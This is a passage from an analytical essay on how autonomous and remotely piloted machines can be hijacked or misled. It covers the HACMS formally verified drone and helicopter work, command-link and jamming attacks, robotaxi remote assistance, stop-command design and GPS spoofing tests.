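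seL4 can serve as a separation kernel, which divides one computer into compartments that communicate only through channels the designers allow. It does this with capabilities. A capability is a token that refers to something in the system, such as a block of memory or a message channel, and sets out what its holder may do with it. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by seL4's developers, explains what they proved about these tokens. No component can ever gain more authority than the designers' policy gives it, or change data that the policy doesn't let it change. With stricter settings, no component can learn another's data without permission either, although this proof leaves out leaks through timing.

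Suppose the camera software is allowed only to send messages to the navigation software. An attacker who takes over the camera software can send false messages, but can't rewrite the navigation software, read the encryption keys or command the motors. These limits hold however many bugs the camera software has, so nobody needs to verify that software.

### A quadcopter that hackers could steal

HACMS researchers assumed that attackers had no physical access to a vehicle but knew everything about it, including its source code. Fisher and colleagues, like Templeton, concentrated on remote attacks because these can be scaled up to many vehicles.

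The programme hired a "red team" of professional hackers led by Draper Laboratory, a non-profit engineering company. The team started with six weeks of unrestricted access to the original vehicles and found serious flaws in every one. One vehicle was a small quadcopter built on open-source software. The team connected to it in flight, made it ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and then flew it themselves.

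The researchers replaced most of the quadcopter's software with about 80,000 lines of new code, much of it written in Ivory, a programming language that rules out many common memory errors. They proved that the drone would discard any malformed or unauthenticated message, and that any valid order it received would eventually reach the motor controller. The red team again had six weeks and the source code, but failed to break in.

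Real vehicles contain old software that nobody is going to rewrite, so for the next, harder test the researchers added a second computer running seL4 and put an ordinary Linux system with a camera program in one of its compartments. They then gave the red team administrator rights inside that compartment, as if a break-in had already succeeded. The red team wrecked the camera program during a flight, but the drone kept flying normally, and in six weeks they never got out of the compartment.

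In 2021, DARPA took the quadcopter to the hacker convention DEF CON and challenged attendees to steal it. According to the seL4 project's website, they failed.

### A helicopter with a pilot on board

The programme's larger aircraft was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly a whole route by itself, although it carries a safety pilot during tests. Boeing's engineers were confident that nobody could hack it, according to DARPA's undated case study *HACMS*. But *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) reports that the red team broke into the original version within an hour. The attackers could have crashed the helicopter or sent it wherever they liked.

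Boeing's engineers did most of the rebuilding, with some help from the researchers. They first put all 87,000 lines of the old mission software into a single compartment on top of seL4. This added no security, but it let them split the software into separate compartments. They then rewrote the parts that handled orders and encryption, and left the camera software in a Linux compartment that they assumed an attacker could take over. The computer that flew the aircraft kept a commercial operating system that had no formal proof. Cofer and colleagues accepted this because the mission computer stood between it and the outside world.

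In February 2017 the helicopter flew a route in Arizona while under attack from inside. One attack came from an infected device in a USB socket used for maintenance, much as Scharre had warned. The other came from camera software that a supplier had supposedly tampered with. The attackers used it to try to divert the helicopter into airspace that was off limits for the test. They compromised some subsystems, but the flight stayed safe and the safety pilot never touched the controls.

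The Little Bird could fly itself before and after the rebuild, but an intruder could take over the flight only in the original version. This is good evidence that design matters a great deal. It doesn't prove that autonomy matters less, because nobody tested two aircraft with the same protections and different degrees of autonomy.

### What the proofs left out

DARPA writes of the programme's results, "To this day, the system has yet to be successfully hacked." The red team's final report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), says the rebuilt vehicles had an unprecedented level of security against many important kinds of attack, but that vulnerabilities remained.

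Some failures came from the specifications. Draper reports that one aircraft violated its geofence, the software boundary meant to keep it inside a set area. Draper doesn't name the aircraft, but Fisher and colleagues describe the Little Bird's geofence as proved correct. A proof shows only that a program matches its specification, and in this case the specification didn't capture what people wanted.

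The red team also found a way to make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles, because its software had a poor model of how fast it could slow down. In a hypothetical case, the software assumes that a vehicle moving at 15 metres per second can brake at 6 metres per second squared. The vehicle would then stop in about 19 metres, so a rule to brake 20 metres from an obstacle looks safe. If the vehicle can manage only 3 metres per second squared, it hits the obstacle at about 10 metres per second even though the software followed the rule.

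DARPA's claim is defensible if it means that nobody has broken out of a compartment. Cofer and colleagues quote the red team as finding no such failure in the verified components. But most of the published accounts come from people who funded or built the system. The least favorable account comes from Draper, which was paid to attack it.

Proofs also depend on their assumptions. Fisher and colleagues describe how the computer scientist John Regehr used random tests to find 325 bugs in compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine code. A few were in CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof, in a section that the proof didn't yet cover and in the proof's model of the hardware. About six years of processor time spent on testing found no errors in the verified middle section. HACMS assumed that the hardware worked correctly and left jamming and many other communications problems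 out of scope.

Another of the builders' assumptions matters more for takeovers: that an authorised user of a military drone may order anything, including a crash. If an attacker steals that user's identity, Cofer and colleagues write, "no straightforward mitigation is possible". HACMS gave strong protection against forged orders, but much less against someone who seizes the control station and sends genuine ones. By the standard of the third view, this is a serious gap because one person still had total authority.

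Isolation also doesn't ensure that data is true. Attackers in the Little Bird's camera compartment could still send wrong data through the permitted channel, so the mission software had to check it. Similarly, a flawless geofence that receives a false satellite position will enforce the boundary in the wrong place.

### Other ways to limit authority

Engineers can give operators different levels of control over a machine. The Little Bird helicopter's protocol for communicating with ground stations has several such levels, so one station can steer the camera while another sets the route. Cofer and colleagues modelled these rules and checked them with a proof tool. Under these rules, someone who seized a station with only camera rights could not redirect the helicopter without first gaining a higher level of control.

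A run-time monitor is a small program that watches a larger one and, when the larger one is about to break a fixed rule, switches to a simple, trusted fallback such as braking, hovering or flying home. The HACMS geofence is one example. It doesn't need to detect whether an attacker or an ordinary bug caused the problem, and it could override a thief at a pilot's console as well as a faulty autopilot.

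Signed updates keep out software that the maker hasn't approved, and Templeton's independent auditors guard against an insider who misuses the signing key. Similarly, a machine can compare readings from different sensors and act only when they agree.

Both of these checks depend on the sensors or auditors failing independently. Suppose an attacker can fool each of two sensors one time in a hundred. If the sensors fail independently, the attacker fools both only once in 10,000 attempts. If the same trick works on both, the second sensor adds no protection. Tam and Jones thought that many sensors on ships share weaknesses. Auditors would have the same problem if they all relied on the same compromised computer.

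These checks often stop the machine instead of letting an adversary take it over. When two sensors disagree or an auditor refuses to sign, the machine has to wait or switch to a safe fallback, and an adversary may cause that on purpose. For a robotaxi at low speed, stopping is usually better than being taken over. But an aircraft can't simply stop in the air, and a weapon that shuts down in battle may leave the people it protects exposed.

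### What the rules require

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions, including those on armed machines that people operate remotely. It requires "appropriate" cybersecurity and protection against tampering, in keeping with the consequences of a mistaken attack or interference by "unauthorized parties". The 2012 version, *DoDD 3000.09*, referred to "loss of control" to such parties. Interference is broader, and would include blinding or misleading a weapon without taking control of it.

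The 2023 text also requires realistic tests against adversaries who adapt, and monitoring to show when a change in the design or surroundings calls for more testing. Weapons that use AI must withstand "adversarial attacks and spoofing". The policy section doesn't require formal proofs or a separation kernel, and leaves the choice of protection to the designers. Fisher notes in *Formal Methods at Scale* that Congress, in a defence act, directed the Pentagon to study the HACMS programme's methods.

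CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that a rapid revision could put American troops and allies at risk, and asked how he would reduce the danger if the revision shortened testing. Testing is probably the most important part of the update for preventing takeovers, because a word like "appropriate" means little until someone has tried to break into the system.

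The UN cybersecurity regulation for road vehicles, R155, also focuses on how the manufacturer manages risk. In countries that apply it, a manufacturer seeking approval for a new type of vehicle must have a system for managing cyber risks during development, production and use. The manufacturer must also assess the risks to that type and take proportionate measures against them. Like the directive, R155 doesn't require a particular architecture.

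### Can a small proof contain a large model?

The obvious objection is that HACMS verified ordinary code, while the most autonomous machines depend on large learned models. These models are hard to verify partly because of their size and partly because their correct behaviour is hard to specify. Fisher and colleagues point out that even a microkernel's correct behaviour is hard to write down. Nobody has an exact description of what makes an image a picture of a pedestrian, so there is no complete specification to verify a pedestrian-recognition model against.

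Supporters of the third view can reply that engineers don't have to prove anything about the model if a small verified part limits what it can do. HACMS researchers treated their quadcopter's camera software as hostile, and the quadcopter still flew safely. But that software was easy to contain because it drew boxes around objects of a chosen colour, and the quadcopter could fly without it. A robotaxi has to steer using its vision model's output, so isolating the model protects the encryption keys and the brake software but doesn't make the steering decisions any safer.

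A run-time monitor can do more if the danger shows up in something simple that it can measure for itself, such as speed, height or distance to an obstacle. It could keep a hijacked delivery drone inside its service area and below a set speed. But the attacker could still make the drone deliver its parcel to the wrong garden or fly into a particular window within those limits.

Weapons are the hardest case because a simple monitor can limit how far the weapon flies, how long it searches and how many times it fires, but can't check its choice of target. A monitor that could tell a tank from a bus would probably need a learned model, which might have the same weaknesses as the weapon's own model.

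## How command links are attacked, and which links autonomous machines keep

The case for disconnecting a machine rests on the assumption that adversaries take machines over mainly through their links. Many attacks on links are publicly known, but most only let outsiders watch a machine or stop it. Researchers have also taken full control of drones and a car whose links had little protection.

### Watching without steering

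In December 2008 American forces in Iraq captured a Shiite militant whose laptop held video from US drones. Militants had been recording the feeds of Predator aircraft with software that cost as little as $25.95, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Iraqi Militants Tap Into UAV Video Feeds Using $25.95 COTS Software*, which relayed a Wall Street Journal report. Officials said they had no evidence that anyone had gained control of a drone.

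The militants could watch the Predator's video but not steer the drone, because the military had encrypted the command channel and not the video. In *Intercepting Predator Video* (2009), the security expert Bruce Schneier thought this was probably the right decision. He argued that encrypting a signal is easy but managing the keys is hard. Each drone has to share a secret key with its ground station, and people have to produce, guard and transport that key, then destroy it after use. This was manageable for the command channel, because the pilots sat at desks on American bases. The video had to reach soldiers of several nationalities, with different security clearances, on many kinds of field terminal. A soldier with the wrong key would have lost the picture, while an eavesdropper learned little from random clips without context. After the news broke, HeraldNet's *Insurgents intercepted drone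 spy videos, Pentagon says* reported that the Pentagon was nevertheless working to encrypt all its drone video from Iraq, Afghanistan and Pakistan.

The virus at Creech Air Force Base in 2011 may have come closer to the controls, but accounts differ on how close. Shachtman (2011), in *Get Hacked, Don't Tell*, wrote that it recorded pilots' keystrokes and that officials at the base knew about it for two weeks without telling the Air Force's network defenders, who learned of it from the press. Two days later, Air Force Space Command contradicted both claims in *Malware Did Not Affect U.S. Air Force Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operations* (2011), stating that the defenders had found the malware themselves and that it stole login details but did not record keystrokes. The infected computers supported drone missions but were separate from the system that pilots use to fly.

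The Air Force had an obvious interest in playing the incident down. Still, neither account describes an intruder flying an aircraft, and if the official one is right, the separation between the two systems kept the malware away from the controls. The defenders found it on portable hard drives that staff used to carry data between computers. Removing the command link would not have stopped malware from spreading this way, because someone also has to load maps and mission plans onto an autonomous aircraft.

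### Taking the controls

In 2013 the security researcher Samy Kamkar demonstrated software that took full control of small hobby drones in flight, including their cameras. It attacked every drone it could detect, one after another. Rash (2013), in *Why It's Easy to Hijack Airborne Drones*, reported that the software affected only one manufacturer's models, all of which had unencrypted links. Kamkar told him it would fail against an encrypted link.

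More expensive drones weren't necessarily better protected. In March 2016, Nils Rodday revealed that an attacker up to two kilometres away could take control of high-end drones used in law enforcement and emergency services, according to Trend Micro's *Security Team Exposes Vulnerabilities in Drones*. The article also describes tests at Johns Hopkins University, where graduate students attacked a hobby drone over its wireless link in three ways. Two of the attacks crashed the drone and the third forced an emergency landing, but the students apparently never steered it.

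In 2015, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek remotely hacked a Jeep that had a driver at the wheel and no command link. They got in through the entertainment system's cellular connection, which nobody had meant to carry driving commands, and could then interfere with the brakes and transmission. Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles. A self-driving car could have the same weakness, even though no one pilots it, if any of its connections leads to the controls.

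Encryption keeps eavesdroppers from reading the orders sent to a drone, and authentication lets the drone detect forged ones. In a common scheme, the control station and the drone share a secret key. The station uses the key and each order to compute a short tag, which it sends with the order. The drone repeats the calculation and discards the order if the tags differ. With a 128-bit tag, a random guess succeeds about once in 3.4 × 10³⁸ attempts. A counter in each message lets the drone reject old orders that an attacker has recorded and resent.

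An attacker who faces such a link has to steal the key, find a flaw in the software that checks the tags, or take over the station that holds the key. HACMS dealt with software flaws by proving that its quadcopter would discard unauthenticated messages, but it had no good defense against an attacker who took over the station.

The demonstrations support the premise for cheap machines with open links, but much less for machines with authenticated links. An enemy did not end up flying the aircraft in either of the military cases. This is weak evidence that seizures are rare, because a government that lost a drone this way, or learned how to take one, would have reasons to keep quiet.

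### Jamming in Ukraine

Jamming is far easier to document, because both sides in Ukraine do it every day. In late 2024, the share of Russian attack drones that reportedly missed their targets because of Ukrainian electronic warfare rose to 45%, according to Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones "lost" due to EW increased to 45%* (2024). Its figures come from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American think tank, and cover Shahed-type drones and decoys, most of which flew a preset route with no pilot. The interference probably disrupted their satellite navigation and not a command link, so drones that need no pilot can evidently still be sent off course in large numbers.

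Short-range attack drones have pilots, and a strike usually fails if the link is lost near the target. Onboard software that guides the drone over the last stretch makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed, according to CSIS's March 2025 report *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. The software can recognise a target from about a kilometre away on average, up from 300 metres, and from as far as two kilometres in the best conditions. At 100 km/h a drone covers one kilometre in 36 seconds, so even if the software took over at that distance, a pilot would control the drone for most of its flight.

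The CSIS report attributes this improvement partly to the software resisting jammers and partly to it making up for unskilled pilots, but gives no separate figure for each effect.

These drones were rare when the report came out. Ukraine had bought about 10,000 of them, or 0.5% of its drone purchases, although the true number may have been much higher. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS report, estimated that the military wanted at least half the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance, which would have meant about a million (Breaking Defense, 2025). Her estimate doesn't show how many the military received.

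Ukrainian and Russian forces also defeat jamming without autonomy, by using fibre-optic drones. Each drone unwinds a thin glass cable behind it, which carries the pilot's orders and the video as light. There is no radio signal to jam, and an outsider would need access to the cable or the control station to forge an order. According to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026), these drones made up 70% of those used by Ukraine's National Guard by September 2026, up from about a fifth.

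The price of a 50-kilometre spool of cable has risen from around $300 to around $2,500, while a complete radio-controlled drone can cost as little as $350, according to Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* (2026). The May analysis describes Ukraine as far less reliant on cable than Russia, which is hard to reconcile with Vivdych's figure of 70%. However, the National Guard is only one part of Ukraine's forces, and its practice may have changed over the summer.

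A fibre-optic cable removes the radio link while keeping the remote pilot. If autonomy is recommended only to prevent jamming, it should therefore be compared with cable control as well as ordinary radio control. Some uses rule out a cable, since a robotaxi can't trail one through a city.

### When someone else owns the link

Even an encrypted link that is very hard to jam can fail if the company that runs it switches it off. From late 2025 Russian units put terminals for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, on their attack drones. Pilots could then steer the drones in real time against targets 50 to 250 kilometres behind the front, according to The Insider's *No connection* (2026). RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine launches verification of Starlink terminals* (2026) reported that the Ukrainian defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, described the drones as low-flying, resistant to electronic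 warfare and difficult to shoot down. On 27 January 2026 one such drone reportedly struck a passenger train in the Kharkiv region and killed six people.

Ukraine responded through the provider, SpaceX. By 31 January Starlink terminals were losing their signal at speeds above 90 km/h. On 5 February SpaceX cut off all terminals not registered in Ukraine, according to *Russians cut off from the Starlink system. Day 1448 of the war* (2026) by the Polish research centre OSW. ISW judged in *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) that the block was already reducing Russia's ability to hit Ukrainian supply lines. When The Insider's article appeared, Rubikon, a Russian drone centre that had regularly posted videos of deep strikes, had posted none since the start of February.

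Russia began to replace the service within days. By 9 February it was sending its troops terminals for its own Yamal and Express satellites and, to guide drones, relying more on a mesh network, in which many small radios pass a signal along. The substitutes worked less well. Soldiers complained that the Yamal dishes were large and easy to spot, lost their signal in wind or rain, and could often handle only text messages. A Ukrainian hacker group said it had offered Russian soldiers a fake registration service and collected the locations of nearly 2,500 terminals from people who wanted their connection back.

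Ukraine had the same problem in October 2026. Its forces use Starshield, SpaceX's military-grade service, on moving vehicles and drones. The Pentagon pays for the network, according to PBS News' *How Starlink disruptions affected Ukraine's battlefield operations* (2026). On the night of 13 October, connections dropped without warning because of new limits on how fast a terminal could move, and troops had to cancel missions, according to The Record's *Ukraine says Elon Musk's Starshield service restored after restrictions disrupted drone missions*. Commanders reported lost drones, according to AP's *What to know about Starshield and why its disruption rattled Ukraine's forces* (2026). The service came back within days, and Ukrainian officials didn't know why it had failed.

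The measured effect on one important task, intercepting Russian jet-powered drones, was small. Ukraine's interception rate fell from 77% to about 74%, according to an ISW assessment in The New Voice of Ukraine's *ISW finds Ukraine's jet-drone defenses remain strong despite Starshield problems* (2026). But Euronews' *Starlink restrictions in Ukraine are back, Zelenskyy says*, published on 12 November 2026, reports the president's complaint that new restrictions were hampering interceptions.

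None of these episodes was a takeover. SpaceX could cut the drones' connection, but it could not have forged the pilots' orders if those were authenticated from end to end. The episodes do favour autonomy in a narrower way, because a drone that can finish its task alone depends less on a company, or on any government that can pressure it.

### The links a driverless car keeps

Driverless cars are the most widely used highly autonomous vehicles, and they still have several links. On 31 March 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey published what seven companies had told him about one of these links, remote assistance. All seven refused to disclose how often people help their cars (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, 2026).

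Waymo's staffing puts a rough upper limit on how much remote help each car can get. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reported that the company has about 70 assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis, or one for every 43 cars. If the assistants were never idle and each helped one car at a time, the average car could get 1.4 minutes of help per hour, or 2.8 minutes if only half the fleet was on the road. The cars must therefore do nearly all their driving without help, although they may ask for it at the most difficult moments.

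Delay is one reason the companies leave the driving to the car. Waymo reported an average one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to its assistants in the United States and 250 milliseconds to those in the Philippines. If the delay is the same in both directions, a car at 35 mph travels nearly 5 metres while a message goes to an assistant in the United States and back, and nearly 8 metres if the assistant is in the Philippines. The car travels further while the assistant decides what to do. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The office found no research or federal standard that sets a limit on delay for remote assistance.

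The delays reported by the other companies vary widely. Nuro gave a figure of 200 milliseconds. May Mobility gave an average of 100 to 140 milliseconds and a worst case of 500, while Zoox's worst case was 333. At Motional, information took 300 milliseconds to get from the car to the person and 80 to come back. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. Tesla's omission matters more because its staff can drive a car directly, which makes its connection a full command link. The 10 mph limit on such driving would restrain an intruder only if the car itself enforced it.

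Markey's office objected to Waymo's overseas staff partly on security grounds, because foreign laws may apply to them instead of American cybersecurity rules. It did not compare how well the companies protect the link. Markey has since asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, to investigate, and is preparing a bill that would set standards for delays, qualifications and reporting (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

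### Wrong advice that a car accepted

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate committee in February 2026 that "you cannot actually hack into it, connect to it, and drive it remotely" (SecureWorld, *Waymo Robotaxi 'Guidance' Operators Raise Security, Safety Concerns*, 2026). That may well be true, but an intruder might still give the car bad advice. All seven companies assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

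An incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026 casts doubt on that assurance. An empty Waymo stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with red lights flashing and stop signs extended. The car then sent remote assistance the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Michigan answered "No," and the car drove past the bus while the stop signs were still out, according to the federal accident investigator's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026). Nobody was hurt. A month earlier, Waymo had announced a recall to update the software of 3,067 cars after other Waymos had passed school buses in the city.

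This was a mistake, not an attack. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. Markey's office wondered whether the assistant had an American driving licence or was looking at an outdated picture. The assistant's location at least rules out the overseas connection as the cause.

The car's request for help matters for security. A car can reject advice that contradicts its own sensors, but it asks for help when its sensors can't settle a question, so it may have no way to check the answer. The companies' safeguard is therefore likely to be weakest in the cases that remote assistance exists to handle. An intruder at an assistant's console could exploit this, but only when a car asked for help, and only by choosing among the answers the car would accept.

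A maker could reduce the danger by having the car accept advice to be more cautious at any time, but advice to be less cautious only when its own sensor data supported it. Under that rule, the Austin car would have kept waiting behind the stop signs despite the false "No". But cars often call for help because they are being too cautious, for example when a plastic bag looks like an obstacle, and under a strict version of the rule the assistant couldn't tell them to go.

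Remote assistance also has safety benefits, which a maker would lose by removing it. In another January 2026 case, a Waymo in Santa Monica hit a child, who had minor injuries. A remote assistant called emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, where it waited for the police, according to the NTSB.

### Moving a fleet without steering it

A robotaxi company also has to let strangers choose its cars' destinations. In San Francisco, the prankster Riley Walz organised 50 people to order Waymos to the same dead-end street at the same time. The cars gathered there, and the company disabled rides until the next morning, according to *A San Francisco 'tech prankster' got 50 Waymos* (Hong, 2026).

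Walz got a group of cars to go where he wanted and cause an obstruction, which is a mild form of takeover, without breaking into any system. Each car drove itself to the address it had received. Authentication could not have prevented this because every order came from a real customer. Waymo's servers could have prevented it by limiting how many cars may head for one small street.

Someone inside those servers could reach the whole fleet at once, without 50 accomplices. The cars would presumably still obey traffic laws and avoid pedestrians, so the intruder would have only slight control over each one. But reach matters as much as control in the product that determines the harm. Maps and traffic reports also come from company servers and can influence a route in a similar way. Hong writes that experts expect attackers to target the systems around robotaxis more often than the steering. The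 only expert Hong quotes works for QNX, which sells software for vehicles and so benefits from concern about their security.

### The dilemma of the stop command

Owners may be most reluctant to give up the remaining link, which carries the stop command. They need it to recall a machine that an adversary has compromised, but outsiders could forge the command.

Polish railways had this problem in August 2023. Over one weekend, people transmitted unauthorised emergency stop signals in several parts of the country, and in some places they also played the Russian anthem over the railway's radios. Trains that received the signal braked. The Record's *Two suspects arrested following Poland railway hack* (2023) reports that the national computer emergency team confirmed dozens of trains had stopped. Police arrested two men, one of them a police officer.

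Officials suspected a Russian attempt to destabilise Poland. The security website Niebezpiecznik said the incidents were probably pranks and objected to calling them hacking, because the signal had no encryption or authentication to defeat (Notes from Poland, *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system*, 2023).

The system was open so that any train or railway post could stop every nearby train in an emergency without first finding the right key. The signal carried only a short distance and could only stop trains. The railway operator said that passengers had never been in danger and that the incidents had affected only the timetable. An open stop command may be a reasonable choice where stopping is safe and a false alarm does little harm. Poland nevertheless planned to replace the system by 2025, mostly with cellular radios that have encryption and authentication.

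Authentication keeps outsiders from forging the command, but it raises the same key-management problem that Schneier described for drone video. If police officers, firefighters and roadside workers all need to be able to stop a robotaxi, many people will hold keys, and some of those keys will get lost or stolen. Designers can limit the damage by making these keys work only for stopping a car.

Jamming can still block a stop command. The alternative is to make the machine halt whenever it stops receiving regular permission to continue. Lost-link behaviour then works as a safety device, because the owner can halt the machine by sending nothing.

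| Design | What a jammer can do | What a forger without a key can do | How the owner halts a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stop channel | Nothing | Nothing | Cannot |
| Open stop signal | Block the stop | Stop the machine | Sends the signal |
| Authenticated stop signal | Block the stop | Nothing | Sends the signal |
| Regular authenticated permission to continue | Stop the machine | Nothing | Withholds permission |

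In the last design, requiring permission more often limits a hijacker but makes the machine easier to stop by jamming. Suppose a drone must receive permission every ten minutes. If an adversary takes it over, the owner can withhold the next permission, so the adversary controls the drone for ten minutes at most. But anyone who can jam the drone for ten minutes can also make it stop. Shortening the interval to ten seconds cuts both the time a hijacker has to do harm and the time a jammer must block the signal to a sixtieth.

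Some robotaxis already do something similar. Several companies told Markey that a car that can't reach an assistant in time will typically pull over and wait for a stable connection. His office pointed out that this assumes the car can pull over safely without the assistant's help. Someone could also strand a car by blocking its connection at the right moment.

A drone that flies home when it loses its link usually depends on satellite positioning, which an adversary may be able to fake. A simpler risk is that an attacker can cut the link and so choose when the drone carries out its programmed response. The students at Johns Hopkins forced a drone to land this way, by cutting it off from its controller so that it landed as its makers had intended.

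All of these designs fail if the intruder controls the software that receives the stop command, because the intruder can make that software ignore it. The owner needs a component, isolated from the rest of the machine, that can cut the power or apply the brakes whatever the main computer is doing. This component can be small enough to verify the way seL4's makers verified their kernel, since it only has to check one kind of message and perform one action.

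## False position signals: what GPS spoofing shows

A drone that flies home after losing its command link has to know where it is. Most drones work this out from satellite signals, and for decades the open civilian signals carried no proof of who had sent them. An adversary who imitates these signals can give a machine a false position without tampering with its link or software, whether or not it has a pilot. Spoofing is therefore a good test of how much safer a machine becomes by operating without a command link.

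### How a receiver finds its position

GPS, the American satellite navigation system, works in much the same way as Europe's Galileo. Each satellite continuously broadcasts its position and the time. A receiver compares that time with its own clock to find how long the signal took to arrive, then multiplies by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. A signal that takes 0.07 seconds has travelled about 21,000 kilometres. A timing error of one millionth of a second changes the calculated distance by about 300 metres.

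Three distances would fix the position if the receiver's clock were perfect. Cheap clocks aren't, so the receiver treats its clock error as a fourth unknown and uses at least four satellites. For each satellite it has one equation:

measured distance = √((x − X)² + (y − Y)² + (z − Z)²) + c × b

Here (x, y, z) is the receiver's position, (X, Y, Z) is the satellite's position, c is the speed of light and b is the clock error. The four unknowns x, y, z and b are the same in every equation, so four satellites are enough to solve for them.

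This calculation is the same whoever sent the signals. If the signals are false but consistent with one another, the receiver calculates correctly and gets a false position.

Civilian GPS signals are unencrypted and unauthenticated, according to Scientific American's *Better Security Measures Are Needed Before Drones Roam the U.S. Airspace*. Their format is public so that anyone can build a receiver, but this also lets anyone study how to copy them. Near the ground, the signals are about as faint as a 50-watt bulb seen from 22,000 kilometres away. The US Department of Transportation described the danger in 2001, but policymakers and manufacturers largely ignored its report for about a decade. Armed forces have separate, encrypted signals, which are much harder to fake without the keys.

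### The drone that Iran captured

In December 2011 Iran captured an RQ-170 surveillance drone that the CIA was operating, with only minor damage to the drone's underside. An Iranian engineer said in an interview that Iran had jammed the drone's link to its American operators, which made it switch to an autopilot that used GPS to return to its base in Afghanistan. Iran then supposedly sent false GPS coordinates, so the drone landed in Iran as if it were at that base.

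Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012), in *Drone Hack*, called these claims "highly questionable" because the drone should have been navigating by encrypted military signals. Some experts suggested that it might have switched to civilian signals when it lost the military ones. Nobody has shown publicly that it did, and a malfunction could also explain why it came down. The case highlighted the fear of spoofing but did not prove it, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV*. Yet Shrestha and colleagues present the spoofing as an established fact, without mentioning the dispute.

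Even as a hypothesis, the Iranian account matters for comparing remotely piloted and autonomous machines, because a remotely piloted aircraft becomes autonomous whenever its link fails. If the engineer was right, Iran first cut the RQ-170 off from its remote pilots and then misled the simple autopilot that took over. The makers of a remotely piloted aircraft may put much less work into its autonomous mode than the makers of a machine meant to fly alone.

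### The Texas drone test

Iran's claim was one reason Todd Humphreys's laboratory at the University of Texas tried the attack itself. On 19 June 2012, at the invitation of the Department of Homeland Security, the researchers hovered a small helicopter drone about 18 metres above the desert at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. They owned the drone, which cost $80,000 and resembled models that police used. They sent it false GPS signals from a hilltop 620 metres away.

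The spoofed signals indicated that the drone was rising, so its autopilot made it descend. An autopilot corrects the error it measures, so a false error makes it move the machine in the opposite direction. The drone headed for the ground until a safety pilot took manual control.

The drone also had an altimeter, and its software ignored the height that GPS reported. But the software still used the vertical speed from GPS to estimate height, and the false speed alone made the estimate wrong. A second sensor helps only if the software can use its readings to override false readings from the first.

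The university called this the first unequivocal demonstration that someone could commandeer a drone by GPS spoofing. But the conditions favoured the attackers. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests* (2012) describes an unprotected drone in ideal conditions, and the researchers knew where the drone was and what it was meant to do.

Spoofing breaks the loop by which an autopilot corrects itself, so an attacker who wants to steer the drone has to take the autopilot's place. This requires knowing the drone's true position to within metres at every moment and predicting how it will react. Shepard and colleagues achieved short-term control in three dimensions. They concluded that making a drone crash isn't difficult, "but fine-grained control certainly is".

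Kerns, Shepard and colleagues (2014), in *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing*, worked out the conditions under which an attacker can capture a drone's navigation, then examined what the attacker can make the drone do afterwards. Their field test produced only rudimentary control. A later experiment, *An Experimental Study of GPS Spoofing and Takeover Attacks on UAVs*, used popular commercial drones in a closed chamber to examine how an attacker might gain full control without causing a crash. Its results don't easily carry over to open air, where an attacker also has to track a distant, moving drone.

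### A yacht with people on the bridge

In June 2013 Humphreys's team tried spoofing at sea, with the captain's consent, on the White Rose of Drachs, a 65-metre yacht crossing the Mediterranean. The researchers sent false signals from the upper deck, and the electronic chart on the bridge showed the yacht drifting slightly off course. The drift wasn't real, so each time the crew steered to correct it, they took the yacht further from its planned route, while the chart showed it following a straight line. No alarm sounded, and the crew didn't notice the diversion.

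The test shows that people can carry out a takeover for an attacker by doing their jobs properly. The attackers were on board, however, so it doesn't show that the attack would work from another ship. Tam and Jones expected a ship's crew to catch false readings by looking out of the window, but on the open sea there may be nothing in view to compare with the chart.

A remote pilot can be misled in the same way. If the pilot tracks the drone on a map that shows the position the drone reports, the pilot sees the false position too. Live video from the drone's camera may help if the pilot can recognise the ground below. The safety pilot in New Mexico had a bigger advantage, being able to see the drone directly and override the autopilot.

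Operators can also make things worse. In May 2012 a reconnaissance drone in South Korea crashed into its own control station, killing an engineer and injuring two operators. According to Scientific American, the most probable cause was North Korean jamming of GPS, followed by a chain of events that included operator mistakes. A source of information that the attacker hasn't touched seems to help, when there is also the time and the means to act on it. That source may be a person or another sensor.

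### Drones with no pilot over Ukraine

The largest body of evidence on machines without a pilot or a command link comes from Russia's Shahed-type attack drones, known in Russia as Geran. The basic versions fly a preset route to stored coordinates and make few decisions of their own, so their record is evidence about reliance on satellite navigation rather than about the judgment of an onboard model.

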